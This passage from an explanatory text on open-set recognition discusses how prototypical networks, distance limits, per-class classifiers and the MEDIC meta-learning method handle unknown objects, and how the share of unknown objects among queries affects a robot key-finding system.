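The query at 20 is far from both classes and probably belongs to neither, yet with squared distances it gets the highest probability of all. The formula only compares the two distances with each other, so a query can get a high probability for the nearer class even when it is far from both. Plain distances reduce this overconfidence, but the query at 20 still gets the same probability as one exactly at the class average.

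Rejecting answers with low confidence would not help here. With squared distances and a 99% confidence threshold, the system would reject only queries between about 1.43 and 2.57, where the two known classes are hard to tell apart, and accept everything further out. Monitors for harmful shift, such as CALD, check whole batches and do not identify which query to reject.

#### Limits on distance

The simplest remedy is to reject any query too far from every class average. With a distance limit of 2, the system accepts the query at 3 and rejects the one at 20.

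But this limit can turn a harmless shift into an error. Suppose background clutter moves every embedding up by 2.5, so an object of the second class moves from 4 to 6.5. It is still nearer to 4 than to 0, so an ordinary prototypical network classifies it correctly. The version with a limit of 2 rejects it because it is 2.5 away. Raising the limit to 3 would fix this case but would also accept more unknown objects. A system that learns from clean videos and works in cluttered rooms will face this trade-off.

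#### One classifier per class

Another approach trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and treats a query as unknown if all of them reject it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, explain why this also tends to reject too many queries from known classes. Each classifier's positive examples come from one class, while its negative examples come from all the others and are far more varied, so the boundary ends up close around the positive examples. An example of a known class in a new style, such as a sketch instead of a photograph, can then fall outside the boundary.

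Their method, MEDIC, uses meta-training to place the boundary more evenly. Suppose the training data contain photographs and sketches of dogs and horses. MEDIC takes a training step on photographs of dogs and sketches of horses, then measures the loss on photographs of horses and sketches of dogs. If g is the gradient for the first pair, h the gradient for the second and α the step size, the loss on the second pair after the step is approximately

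loss before the step − α · (g · h)

The product g · h is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. Minimising the loss after the step therefore favours weights for which learning from one pair also helps with the other. Because the pairs differ in style and class, the network has to find boundaries that work for both pairs.

Wang and colleagues report that MEDIC beat several earlier methods when the test included unknown classes and remained competitive when it did not. However, MEDIC trains on full labelled datasets from several styles and does not adapt to a support set, so the result may not hold for a user with four videos of their keys. The few-shot study of action recognition is more directly relevant. Its models learned to reject unknown actions without losing accuracy on the known ones.

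#### How often unknown objects appear

The harm from false rejections and false acceptances depends on how common unknown objects are among the queries. Suppose a recogniser rejects 90% of unknown objects and 10% of known ones.

| In 100 frames | Known objects wrongly rejected | Unknown objects wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95 known, 5 unknown | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 known, 95 unknown | 0.5 | 9.5 |

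The same recogniser gets about two-thirds of its rejections wrong in the first case and about two-thirds of its acceptances wrong in the second.

ORBIT's cluttered videos are like the first case, since the target object is visible about 95% of the time. The correct answer for every frame is also one of the user's own objects, so learning to recognize frames that contain none of them doesn't improve a system's score. Massiceti and colleagues list such frames as a problem for future research. Someone searching a room for lost keys is in the second case, because the camera mostly records other things.

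*RoboFind* deals with this by separating the search from the decision about whether an object is the user's. The robot approaches an object that seems to fit, and the system compares it with stored views of the user's own object. If they don't match, the robot keeps searching. An error in this comparison could make the robot pass the right keys or stop at the wrong ones.
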